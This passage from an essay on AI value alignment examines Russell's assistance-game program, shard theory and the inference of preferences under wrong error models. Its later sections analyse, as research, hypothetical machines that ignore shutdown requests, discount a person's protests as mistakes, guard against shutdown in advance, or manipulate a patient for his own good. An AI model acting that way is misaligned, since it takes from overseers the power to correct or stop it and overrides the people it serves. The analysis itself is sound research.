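Direct evidence for shards is thin, and nobody has identified one in a human brain. Stephan Guyenet's *The Hungry Brain* (2017) describes a similar competition in the lamprey, a primitive fish. Separate regions of its brain produce signals for tracking prey, fleeing and other behaviours, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest signal through. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023) examines a neural network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. The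 network pursued different goals in different contexts, and the researchers could partly redirect it by altering eleven internal channels that tracked the cheese. This suggests that reinforcement can produce goals that depend on context, at least in a simple artificial learner, but it is weak evidence about human friendship.

### Putting the context into the state

Expected utility theory can easily accommodate Leo's choices. The designers of an assistance game can add his surroundings, and even what he is thinking about, to the state. "A pastry while standing outside the bakery" then has a different utility from "a pastry while planning at home", so his choices are consistent.

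The difficulty comes when the machine can choose the context. Suppose it assigns utilities of 4 to stopping and 2 to walking on when Leo is outside the bakery, and 3 to walking to the café along a quiet street. When planning his route, it will send him past the bakery, where he will stop, because 4 is more than 3. If we subtract 2 from both bakery utilities, stopping is worth 2 and walking on is worth 0. Leo's choices outside the bakery stay the same, but the machine will now send him along the quiet street.

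Leo's choices at the bakery can't show which pair of numbers is right, however many the machine observes. His choice of route could help, but he makes it at home, so the machine would be using the shards active at home to evaluate what happens elsewhere. That may be sensible, since people often plan more calmly than they shop. But as with Bob and the conspiracy theories, adding information to the state does not settle whose judgement the numbers should represent.

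A well-known economic model makes this choice explicitly. Pope thinks that hiding the Oreos would make no sense for someone with fixed utilities for fitness and for biscuits, since they could simply weigh one against the other. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, showed how someone with a complete ranking could still want to hide them, if the ranking covers sets of available options as well as the options themselves. They give a set A the utility

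U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max[v(y)],

where x and y can each be any option in A, u measures how good an option is on reflection, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose an apple has u = 5 and v = 0, and an Oreo has u = 2 and v = 2. A kitchen with only apples is worth 5. If there are Oreos too, the person still eats an apple, because 5 + 0 is more than 2 + 2, but resisting the biscuit costs 2, so the kitchen is worth only 3. If the Oreo's temptation rises to 4, the person eats it, and the kitchen is worth 6 − 4 = 2. In both cases they do better to keep the biscuits out of the house. Pope's example therefore rules out a utility function over snacks alone, but not every utility function.

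This model can be tested because it predicts that the value of having two sets of options together lies between the values of having each set alone. Someone who would rather have both apples and Oreos in the house than either one alone, perhaps because they like variety, would contradict this prediction.

A function that can vary freely with context makes no such predictions. Suppose Leo's choice could depend on twenty features of his situation, such as whether he is hungry or whether his friend is there. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 2²⁰ possible contexts, or slightly more than a million. A machine that let his preferences differ in every context could not predict his choice in one it had never observed. Even if Leo made 100 choices a day and never repeated a context, it would need about 29 years to observe them all. If the machine instead assumes that each feature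 adds or subtracts a fixed amount, it has only about twenty numbers to learn and can make predictions for new contexts. Expected utility theory does not supply this assumption, so if the predictions succeed, it is mostly because of the assumption rather than the theory.

Shard theory has a similar weakness. Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) presents it as a research program to explain how a learner's history of reinforcement determines its values, in both people and AI models. But nobody has a complete record of the rewards in a person's life, or a formula that turns such a record into the strength of a shard. Without these, someone could explain almost any choice by supposing that the person has a shard for it.

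### A function that describes without causing

Defenders of expected utility can also reply that the theory was never meant to describe what happens in the brain. It is compatible with any mechanism that produces preferences satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and a collection of shards could produce such preferences.

Pope objects that anything, even a rock, can count as maximising some utility function. He gives a less obvious example from machine learning, where researchers can replace some neural networks with a procedure that minimises an explicit "energy function" and behaves identically. Yet studying the energy function would reveal no more about what the network favours than studying the network's millions of internal numbers.

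The axioms do exclude some behaviour if the options are described narrowly enough, as the Allais paradox shows. Pope's objection is strongest when a defender adds details to the options until no behaviour conflicts with the axioms. Even a chess blunder is then the best move for someone who wanted to lose in that position. A machine could not use a utility function built this way to work out whether Leo's stop at the bakery was a mistake. Such a machine would help people repeat their mistakes, so Russell needs a function that some of their behaviour fails to maximise.

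### Whether reflection would produce one utility function

Perhaps Leo's shards will become more coherent as he gets older. Filan suggested to Pope that shards that interact in complicated ways might learn to avoid waste, and so come close to maximising expected utility. Pope replied that he used to think shards would make every trade that benefited them, but now thinks this would take far too much computation.

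As an example of such a trade, suppose that stopping at the bakery scores +2 by the food shard's standard and −5 by the friendship shard's, and that Leo usually stops. When he is out with his friend, he usually agrees to a restaurant with bad food that his friend slightly prefers, which scores +2 by the friendship standard and −5 by the food standard. If Leo resolves to skip the bakery and suggest a different restaurant, he gives up two small gains and avoids two larger losses.

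Let p be the share of these occasions that involve the bakery. Compared with his old habits, the resolution changes his average result by

5 − 7p by the food standard, and

7p − 2 by the friendship standard.

Both are positive when p is between about 0.29 and 0.71. At p = 0.5, Leo gains 1.5 by each standard. But if he expects p to be 0.5 and it turns out to be 0.8, he loses 0.6 per occasion by the food standard. Pope argues that a person has many shards and could face an enormous number of contexts, so finding the right trades would require forecasts that nobody can make.

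This is a good argument against perfect coherence, but Russell does not claim that people achieve it, since he treats them as boundedly optimal. A more serious problem for Russell is that Leo could improve on his old habits in several ways. At p = 0.5, Leo might skip the bakery every time but suggest a different restaurant only half the time. He would then gain 0.25 by the food standard and 2 by the friendship standard. Both resolutions are better than his old habits by both standards, but they weight the standards differently. His shards do not determine which resolution he will adopt, so a machine could not work out his eventual utility function from them alone.

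People can also change their behaviour much faster than habits usually change. Someone who becomes convinced that pigs can suffer may give up pork within a week, even if they have liked it since childhood. A prisoner of an oppressive regime can act out whatever values the guards demand. One can explain this by adding a planner to the theory, which predicts how each shard would respond to a possible future and looks for plans that satisfy as many shards as possible. On this view, people are roughly utility maximisers after all, and their utility function is a weighted sum of what their shards favour.

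This is the most promising way to reconcile the two theories, but the planner has to interpret shards that are not yet preferences about outcomes. Someone who flinches at spiders may conclude that they want a life without spiders, or that the flinch is a nuisance a therapist could remove. Someone raised never to lie may come to see honesty as an absolute rule, or as a useful way of treating others well. Each interpretation leads to a different utility function, and the habit alone does not show which is correct. People also do much of what they do without reflection, so the planner does not always control their behaviour. A machine could still learn the utility function a person has reached through reflection, but it would have to avoid pushing them towards one interpretation while they were still deciding.

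### The theory since 2022

Alignment researchers quickly adopted the word "shard", but some complained that what the theory got right was mostly known from earlier work on the brain, and that its new vocabulary made that work harder to find. As of November 2025, the series by Pope and colleagues still consisted of twelve essays, all from 2022. Pope was defending the theory in 2023, although he had dropped the idea that shards would make every beneficial trade. That defense is too old to establish whether he or Turner still holds the theory.

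An older psychological account of values and context suits Russell's program better. According to Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, people's values apply across situations, but a value influences their actions only when the situation makes it relevant. *Value Faces* (2026) uses this theory to study how people present themselves in different relationships. It examines which values a relationship brings out in someone rather than their general priorities. A woman who talks about achievement with her manager and about kindness with her sister may care about both all the time.

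If Schwartz is right, θ could stay the same while the situation determined which parts of it affected her behaviour. Shard theory would explain the same conversations without assuming she has any general priorities. The two accounts are easier to distinguish when contexts overlap, for example if her sister falls ill during an important week at work. Someone with stable priorities should resolve this conflict in much the same way whether her manager or her sister asks. If her answer depends on who asks, and she stands by each answer when she gives it, a machine looking for one fixed θ will not find it in what she tells them.

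## Whether preferences can be inferred with a wrong model of the person

Russell could call Leo's stop at the bakery a mistake and keep the single utility function. The program can treat most departures from expected utility as mistakes, but a machine would then have to tell errors from preferences, and its evidence is mainly the person's behaviour.

### A bet that many people refuse

Maya has €30,000 in savings. Someone offers her a bet with an even chance of winning €110 or losing €100, and she refuses, although the bet would gain her €5 on average. Expected utility theory can explain this with a curved utility function, on which each extra euro is worth less than the one before. If her utility were the logarithm of her wealth W, she would refuse whenever

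(W + 110)(W − 100) < W²,

which means whenever she had less than €1,100. With €30,000 she should accept.

A more sharply curved function would fit her refusal but would imply strange choices. Suppose she would refuse the bet at any level of wealth. Then each €210 increase in her wealth must cut the value of an extra euro by at least an eleventh. If she became €21,000 richer, an extra euro would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of its present value to her. Matthew Rabin showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that such a person would also have to refuse an even chance of losing €1,000 or winning any sum, however large. So although a curved utility function is a good explanation when someone with very little money refuses the bet, it is a poor explanation of Maya's refusal.

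Loss aversion explains her refusal better. It is central to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. In one experiment, people imagined receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then chose between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more. Of these, 84 per cent took the certain 500. Others imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Of these, 69 per cent gambled, although both groups faced the same final sums. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people give too much weight to small probabilities, and they later estimated that losses count a little more than twice as much as gains. If Maya counts losses double, the bet is worth ½·110 − ½·200 = −45 to her.

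Prospect theory describes what people do but leaves open whether they are making a mistake. Maya might laugh at her caution if someone showed her that refusing fifty such bets a year costs her about €250. Or she might already know this and refuse because losing €100 would spoil her week and winning €110 could not make up for that. In that case, her utility function could include the loss aversion, because a complete future, in Russell's sense, includes the spoiled week.

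| Why Maya refuses | How a machine should help |
|---|---|
| Her utility function is curved | Refuse such bets now, and reconsider if she becomes much richer |
| She is loss-averse and would regard this as a mistake | Show her what refusing costs, and help her accept small bets |
| She is loss-averse and endorses it | Refuse such bets, and keep them away from her |

Suppose a machine that manages her savings assigns probability q to her loss aversion being a mistake and 1 − q to her endorsing it. Accepting the bet for her is worth 5 in the first case and −45 in the second, so the machine should accept if 5q > 45(1 − q), which means q is above 0.9. Watching her refuse a thousand more bets won't change q, because both hypotheses predict the refusals equally well. A machine that starts with q at 0.95 will therefore keep accepting the bet for her, even if she endorses her loss aversion.

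### Many explanations of the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, so it is the error model. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce exactly the person's behaviour.

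For any reward function at all, some planner makes it fit. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the person's actual behaviour regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann describe several other pairs that nobody would accept but that fit perfectly:

| What the person wants | How the person acts on it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Does what they do, whatever the reward |
| To do exactly what they do | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
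| To avoid doing exactly what they do | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The opposite of what they really want | Reverses the reward first, then plans as they really do |

The last row describes a person who reliably works against their own goals. If someone exercises every day because they want to be healthy, a machine could conclude that they want to be ill but consistently act against that goal, and it could then make them ill in an attempt to help.

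Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also leaves several reward functions open, but observing the person in more situations can often narrow them down. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already has a full description of what the person would do in every situation, and the ambiguity still remains. If the machine has no information about the planner, then whatever it does, its regret under some possible reward function will be at least half of the worst regret possible.

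When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour also produces that behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The first three pairs in the table add only a few instructions to that program, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The fourth adds only two minus signs to the correct pair, so the two are about equally simple, and simplicity cannot be used to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

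They also argue, less formally, that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones because it must specify how strong each bias is. For example, an anchoring experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument may fail if the brain really does produce behaviour by planning towards goals, because the correct pair might then be the shortest description of that behaviour, however complex it is. Even then, its exact opposite would be almost as short.

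A machine could rule out the reversed person by assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it concerns what counts as rational and cannot come from observation. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. But assuming that people are fairly rational doesn't show whether Maya's loss aversion is a mistake or something she values, because she is fairly rational either way.

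Knowing how a person reached a decision might help us infer her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from a confident opponent. She may want to win, and judge from the probabilities that his hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is stronger. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could read the procedure she followed, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose. But we would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards, the opponent and winning.

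### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a machine could learn both a person's planner and their rewards. They simulated people who moved around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged how often a move would go wrong. Each type also had a noisy version. The machine modeled the planner with a neural network. The table shows the reward the machine earned by acting on what it had inferred, as a share of the maximum and averaged over all the types.

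| How the machine models planning | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes that people plan perfectly | 67% |
| Assumes the Boltzmann rule | 80% |
| Learns from other tasks where it knows the rewards | 90% |
| Learns without known rewards, starting from perfect planning | 86% |
| Learns without known rewards or a starting assumption | 3% |

The last row is close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A machine that assumed nothing about how people plan learned almost nothing useful about their rewards, but a rough assumption that they plan well fixed most of the problem.

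The neural network was also a worse planner than an exact calculation. For simulated people who planned perfectly, a machine with an exact planner earned 98 per cent of the maximum, compared with 87 per cent for one that had learned the planner from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases, but their detailed results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner did better with all six types of noise-free person, while the learned planner did better with five of the six noisy types, sometimes by more than 80 percentage points.

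The experiments involved no real people. The method also assumes that a person has the same biases in every task, but Maya may be cautious with money and reckless on a bicycle. To learn from tasks with known rewards, researchers must already know what she wants in some tasks. They can reasonably assume they know this for a game of chess, but for a bet they would be assuming the preferences they are trying to infer.

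If the machine has a correct model of a person's bias, the bias can even help it infer what they prefer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would avoid a hole whichever of two rewards they preferred, so their path wouldn't show which one that was. An optimist would take the risk and head for the reward they liked more, so the machine could infer their preference from the path. The program therefore doesn't need people to be rational, as long as the machine correctly models how they depart from rationality.

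### Errors as good use of limited thought

Resource-rational models are meant to derive people's errors from a single assumption, that a person thinks only as long as thinking is worth the time and effort. This is close to Russell's idea of bounded optimality. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues applied the assumption to anchoring in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018).

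Suppose a buyer estimates the value of a used car by starting from the seller's price, which is €800 too high, and each minute of thought halves the remaining error. If every euro of error costs the buyer a euro and every minute of thought costs c, then thinking for k minutes costs

800/2ᵏ + c·k.

When a minute costs the buyer €40, stopping after four minutes is best and leaves an error of €50. If the buyer is in a hurry and a minute costs €120, stopping after two minutes is best and leaves an error of €200. The model therefore predicts that errors will be biased towards the seller's price and grow with time pressure. The Boltzmann rule doesn't predict either pattern, so the model is an improvement on treating errors as noise.

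But the model doesn't fully separate values from errors. A buyer who stops after two minutes may be in a hurry, or may have plenty of time and care a third as much about the money. Both explanations lead to the same estimate but call for different help. We could tell which is right by observing the buyer's other choices, if we know how the burden of thinking varies between choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this approach could in theory reinterpret many biases as sensible in the environments where people evolved. They doubt anyone could do this in practice, and they object that it wrongly assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution. This objection is weaker against a model of someone buying a car, where researchers can measure time pressure directly. It is stronger against a resource-rational account of Maya, because her refusal takes hardly any thought.

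### Asking people which choices were mistakes

The most direct way to find out why Maya refuses is to ask her. Suppose the machine initially assigns a probability of 50 per cent to her loss aversion being a mistake and 50 per cent to her endorsing it. It shows her the cost of fifty refusals, and she says she would still refuse. If people who endorse their loss aversion say this 90 per cent of the time and people who are mistaken say it 20 per cent of the time, the probability that she endorses it rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent.

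Her answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. The calculation assumes that people tend to recognise their mistakes when someone points them out. If the machine assumes instead that mistaken people defend their choices as firmly as people who are right, it will learn nothing from her answer. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's own judgements can settle the matter, because the order of questions can change how they describe their values. They also cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

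These findings show that people's judgements are unreliable evidence, but a machine can allow for this. A greater worry is that the machine chooses the question and the argument, and could learn which ones produce the answer it predicts.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) develops a related method for robots. People who demonstrate a task may neglect some of the things they care about, so the robot asks for more demonstrations that target what they may have overlooked. The method assumes that one reward function lies behind both sets of demonstrations, but that people attend to different things in each. The robot can then treat an omission in the first set as inattention, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would treat it as a sign that the person didn't care. The robot would misinterpret the preferences of someone who had changed their mind between the two sets.

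Other recent work makes reward inference more precise when the error model is right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a machine can apply what it has learned to new environments without fully identifying the reward function, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the environments it learned from. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a way to recover a single reward function under the maximum-entropy model, a close relative of the Boltzmann rule. It also notes that this model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring.

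A good fit is therefore no evidence that the model is right. If Maya refuses the bet 90 per cent of the time, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 implies that refusing is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than accepting. This number is well defined, and collecting more data won't change it, but it has the wrong sign if refusing is a mistake. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even very mild mistakes in the error model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

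### Obedience under a wrong model

The program's safety argument depends on the machine treating a person's objection as evidence about θ. A machine with a misspecified model of the person may discount the objection. Suppose it models Maya as valuing only money, in proportion to the amount, and making random mistakes. As in the choice between the two countries, the Boltzmann rule then fits best with β = 0, so the machine will conclude that she is a poor judge and have no reason to defer to her.

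Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell (2017) studied this problem in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, using a game where a person gives a robot orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. They proved that if the person is not perfectly rational, a robot with the right model serves the person better by sometimes disobeying. As the robot learns what the person wants, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for them.

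Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots the wrong list of things the person might care about. Robots with extra, irrelevant features on the list obeyed more than they should have, but still did better than a robot that followed every order. Robots with features missing from the list obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose a travel assistant considers price and speed but not carbon emissions, and its owner orders a train that is slower and more expensive than the plane. If the assistant assumes that nobody likes paying more or travelling longer, it will treat the order as a mistake and book the flight. An assistant that also considered emissions could learn why the owner wanted the train. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few.

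They also suggest a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them. If it often can't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this reduced the harm from missing features without losing the benefits of a correct model. The test would catch the travel assistant if the owner often took the train, but it would miss a machine that wrongly treats Maya's loss aversion as a mistake, because that machine predicts her choices perfectly.

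*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which one wrong sign in a machine's code makes it ignore requests to shut down. The machine can take an action worth 2 − 52θ to the person or another worth 1, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10 per cent of cases, the code mistakenly gives the value of the first action as 2 + 52θ. The machine then calculates that this action is worth at least 2, so it ignores both the person's advice and any request to shut down. In the 5 per cent of cases where the code is wrong and θ is 1, the person loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, more than the person can gain in all the other cases together. Hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown request makes it worth using again, unless it can avoid the situation in which the person could make the request.

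Carey concludes that the program's theorems about deference cannot replace a working off switch, because people want one for cases in which the designers have made a mistake. Some of the guarantees require more than a correct model of θ. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will respect shutdown requests if several conditions hold, including that the person never requests a shutdown without needing one and that the machine knows everything the person has observed. Both of these conditions would probably fail for an assistant that people use every day.

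### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has raised another objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains that the objection depends on letting the machine refuse to switch off, keep learning about the person, and then act on what it has learned, an option that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left out of the off-switch game. In the earlier example, deferring to a person who errs 10 per cent of the time was worth 4.92. If the machine could learn the act's true value some other way, it could expect 6 without leaving the decision to the person.

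This may be acceptable if the machine's model of the person is right, because the machine will end up doing what is best for them. With a wrong model, it will eventually reach a wrong conclusion that it expects no further evidence to change. Yudkowsky argues that the machine can foresee this stage and will protect itself from shutdown in advance. The machine needn't be certain of anything, because Russell's own averaging argument applies once it expects no more useful evidence.

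Russell replied that a machine could become certain of a very bad utility function only if its designers had ruled out all the better ones from the start. He would give the machine a broad prior that gradually converges on the truth, and have it act cautiously and ask permission in the meantime. He argued that if the prior excluded the person's exact utility function but included one that gave them 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they would probably still do much better than they could alone. He added that "keep observing" is an action the person may want to stop, so a machine unsure whether observing is harmless should ask about that too. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on something far from human values, and that the machine would not let anyone correct the rule.

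*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows how a machine can have an incentive to resist shutdown even when its model of the person is right. In one example, the machine can take an action worth −1 or another worth 1, and the game lasts 100 rounds. It proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut down. In a single-round game it would obey, but here it does better to stay on and propose the second action. Adding a third response, "wait", solves this problem, because the person would then choose shutdown only if neither action were worth taking. But the machine may still ignore the request if it knows that people sometimes choose shutdown by mistake, and mistakes become more likely as plans grow longer and harder to evaluate.

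Russell's answer is convincing if the true θ, or something close to it, is among the machine's hypotheses and the error model is good. Maya's case shows why a broad prior over θ alone is not enough. Suppose the machine has concluded that her loss aversion is a mistake and starts accepting bets for her. She loses €100 and tells it to stop. Because the machine already expected her to dislike losses too much, it can attribute her protest to the same mistake instead of treating it as evidence that it has misjudged her preferences.

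The machine would need to consider several models of Maya's errors, including one in which she means what she says. This helps only if her protest is more likely under that model than under the others, and if the machine gives that model enough weight to affect its decision. Designers could also limit what counts as an error, for instance by requiring the machine to accept a considered request to stop regardless of how rational it estimates her to be. This limit would protect Maya, but it would not follow from maximising her expected utility.

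Changing preferences help the program somewhat here. If Maya's tastes can change every year, the machine will never finish learning about them, so it always has a reason to pay attention to her. But this protects her only where the machine expects her preferences to change. If it treats her loss aversion as a permanent mistake, it will ignore her protests about bets even while it keeps learning about her taste in music.

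### What another theory of value would inherit

Giving up utility functions would remove some of these difficulties. Nobody would have to explain Maya's refusal by the curve of a function over total wealth, or put the gain of 5 if she is mistaken and the loss of 45 if she is not on a common scale. The Boltzmann rule treats her inconsistent choices as noise, but a theory that allowed preference gaps could treat some of them as signs that she has no ranking.

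Armstrong and Mindermann's result would still hold if we replaced the reward function with a set of utility functions, a collection of shards or a list of moral rules, because some error model would still connect almost any version of the replacement to the same behaviour. The result does not apply to theories on which people never make mistakes, but a machine guided by one of those could not help anyone avoid a mistake. Missing features are just as general a problem. An assistant that has never considered emissions will misunderstand its owner's principles as badly as it misunderstands their preferences.

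The objection from finished learning depends mainly on how the machine chooses. It applies to any machine that works out what is best for someone, whether "best" means preferences, needs or virtues, and then takes the action it expects to achieve the most of it. A machine would avoid the objection if it stopped when a person with the right authority told it to, without first estimating whether stopping is best. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that even this rule should depend on the circumstances, since different situations may call for different responses to a shutdown request. The designers would then have to say who has the authority and when the machine must obey.

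## Serving reasons, norms and roles instead of preferences

The role a machine fills could supply such rules. Most people know roughly when a nurse, a bank clerk or a taxi driver should follow or refuse an instruction, without working out anybody's utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow similar standards. Under their proposal, machines would still learn what people prefer, but would treat those preferences as evidence of what people value rather than as goals to satisfy.

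### What the critics reject

They call the view they oppose "preferentist" and divide it into four theses. Three of them concern a single person:

- People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.

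The remaining thesis extends alignment to many people by aggregating their preferences. Russell already denies that people behave as expected-utility maximisers, so much of the criticism of people's rationality doesn't apply to his view. He does disagree with the critics on the thesis about alignment, which is close to the first of his three principles.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference matching for narrow tasks, but they object to using preferences as the target for a general assistant that helps a person in every part of life for years. In a narrow task such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people readily weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, and a reward function can represent those trade-offs.

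They argue that a preference contains too little information for this, because it ranks one option above another without recording why. Suppose two people never order meat, one because she objects to killing animals and the other because he dislikes the taste. Their choices are the same, but they may disagree about meat grown from cells in a factory. A machine could predict this disagreement from their reasons but not from their past choices alone.

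### How reasons become a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from their reasons. These include desires, judgements that something is beautiful or unfair, and acts of will such as committing to a career. They propose a model of this process with three stages:

- Evaluate: the person judges the options separately by each value that matters to them.
- Commensurate: the person weighs these judgements against each other, as far as they can, to produce a ranking that may have gaps.
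- Decide: the person chooses an action in light of that ranking.

Suppose the nurse from the earlier example is choosing between a train that costs €90 and takes four hours and a bus that costs €40 and takes six. In the first stage she judges price and time separately. On a short holiday she counts each hour of travel as equivalent to spending €30, so the train comes to €90 + 4 × €30 = €210 and the bus to €40 + 6 × €30 = €220, and she takes the train. A month later she has less money and a good book to read, so she counts each hour as only €20. The train now comes to €170 and the bus to €160, so she takes the bus. Her judgements of price and time are the same on both trips, but she weighs them differently.

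When she compares the hospital job with the research job abroad, she can judge each by how close it keeps her to her family and how interesting the work is. If she cannot weigh these against each other, the second stage leaves the two jobs unranked. The model therefore allows for incommensurable values without treating her hesitation as noise.

A defender of utility functions could include a person's reasons in the function as features, such as hours of travel or animals killed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a utility function always puts the features on a common scale, even when the person does not. They also reply that many values are not features a machine can simply observe. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, a machine has to estimate what the person being helped was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. This second reply is weaker, since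 a utility function could take that estimate as an input.

The model describes how people decide and is not a design for machines. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that people go through all three stages every time, since habit often replaces them. They offer no experiment that tests the model against a utility function that varies with context. The model also gives a machine more to infer, because different values and different ways of weighing them can produce the same choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may reveal too little. They suggest that language models could help, because these models have learned from human text how people use words like "helpful" and "fair".

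### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant follow the ideal of a good assistant instead of preferences. They leave the details for society to decide but suggest several standards. A good assistant does not presume to know what someone prefers. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It respects the values behind people's requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves. It lets those values change but does not manipulate them. It refuses to harm others.

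They argue that developers already train AI systems this way but describe it differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a model learns to produce the kind they choose. These people are usually paid workers, and the developer asks them which answer is more helpful or less harmful. Their choices show how well an answer meets a standard, not what they want for themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this interpretation and adds that a deployed model keeps working from a snapshot of these judgements while its users and the world change.

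The two approaches differ over Alice's diet. Suppose she asks her assistant in January to help her eat well and refuse unhealthy food, then asks it one evening in March to order a burger.

A machine that serves her preferences has to estimate which request she would stand by. Let p be the probability that she would stand by tonight's. Suppose the burger is worth 4 to her if she would and −6 if she would rather the machine had refused, while refusing is worth 0. The machine can also ask whether she is sure, which irritates her at a cost of 1 but gets a reliable answer. Its options are then worth

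order: 4p − 6(1 − p)

ask: 4p − 1

refuse: 0.

It should ask when p is between 0.25 and about 0.83. If p is lower, it should refuse without discussion, and if p is higher, it should order the burger without mentioning January.

An assistant that follows its role would start from what it owes someone who asked for this kind of help. It would probably remind Alice of her request whatever its estimate of p, because she asked for support and not only for good results. It might also have asked her in January what she meant by eating well. Edelman and colleagues suggest that an assistant should ask whether someone who wants to live healthily cares about, for example, vitality and joy in physical activity or better test results. If Alice wanted the energy to play football with her daughter, a burger with the team after a match may not conflict with her reasons.

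The assistant's role gives less guidance if Alice hears the reminder and still wants the burger. Respect for her autonomy favours ordering it, but the standard that her values can take priority over her requests favours refusing. A waiter would bring the burger, while a coach she had hired to say no would refuse. A general assistant has no settled tradition to follow, so what it should do may depend on which of these roles Alice meant to give it, and that is a question about her preferences.

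*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across levels of abstraction and periods of time, and notes that it is unclear which layer a machine should obey. Alice's hunger tonight, her plan for the year and her wish to be a healthy parent are three such layers. A role's standards can specify in advance which layer counts, but the good assistant's standards do not yet do so.

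Over several months the role-follower has a clearer advantage. A machine rewarded for Alice's later satisfaction has an incentive to soothe away her worries about food. A machine that follows a rule against manipulation must not do this, however content it would make her, but it can still accept that she has changed her mind for her own reasons. This advantage depends on training the machine to follow the rule, and not merely to impress the people who judge its answers.

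### Respect for a person's will

In *Humanity Compatible*, the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright (2023) draws on Immanuel Kant to object to Russell's program. People can act for moral reasons as well as to get what they want, and Kant called this capacity their "humanity". Wright argues that a machine should interpret people's behaviour as an effort to govern themselves by reasons.

In Wright's main case, a patient refuses a treatment because he is afraid of the pain, although he knows it would be best for him overall. She thinks that on the economic account, his refusal can only be a mistake that better information would correct. In her view he is irrational, because he knows what he should do and gives in to fear. She worries that a preference-serving machine would conclude that he "really" wants the treatment and then force or manipulate him into having it. Her Kantian machine would first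 respect his refusal and then help him overcome his fear.

Wright's description fits a theory that infers preferences directly from choices better than it fits Russell's. Russell accepts that people act against their own preferences, so he can agree that the patient prefers the future with the treatment and that fear is stopping him. But this makes Wright's worry more serious, because a machine that attributes the refusal to fear has a reason to discount it.

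Russell could reply that most people strongly prefer not to be manipulated, and that the machine would take this into account. Wright anticipates this reply and argues that such a machine would still treat the patient like a child who won't take her medicine, because it would value his consent only as a means to his overall good. The difference can affect what the machine does. Suppose the treatment would benefit him by 100 units and being manipulated would harm him by 30. A machine that adds these up will manipulate him, whereas a Kantian machine, which treats his refusal as binding, will not, however large the benefit. The drawback is that the Kantian machine will sometimes let people suffer avoidable harm from fears they would be glad to have lost.

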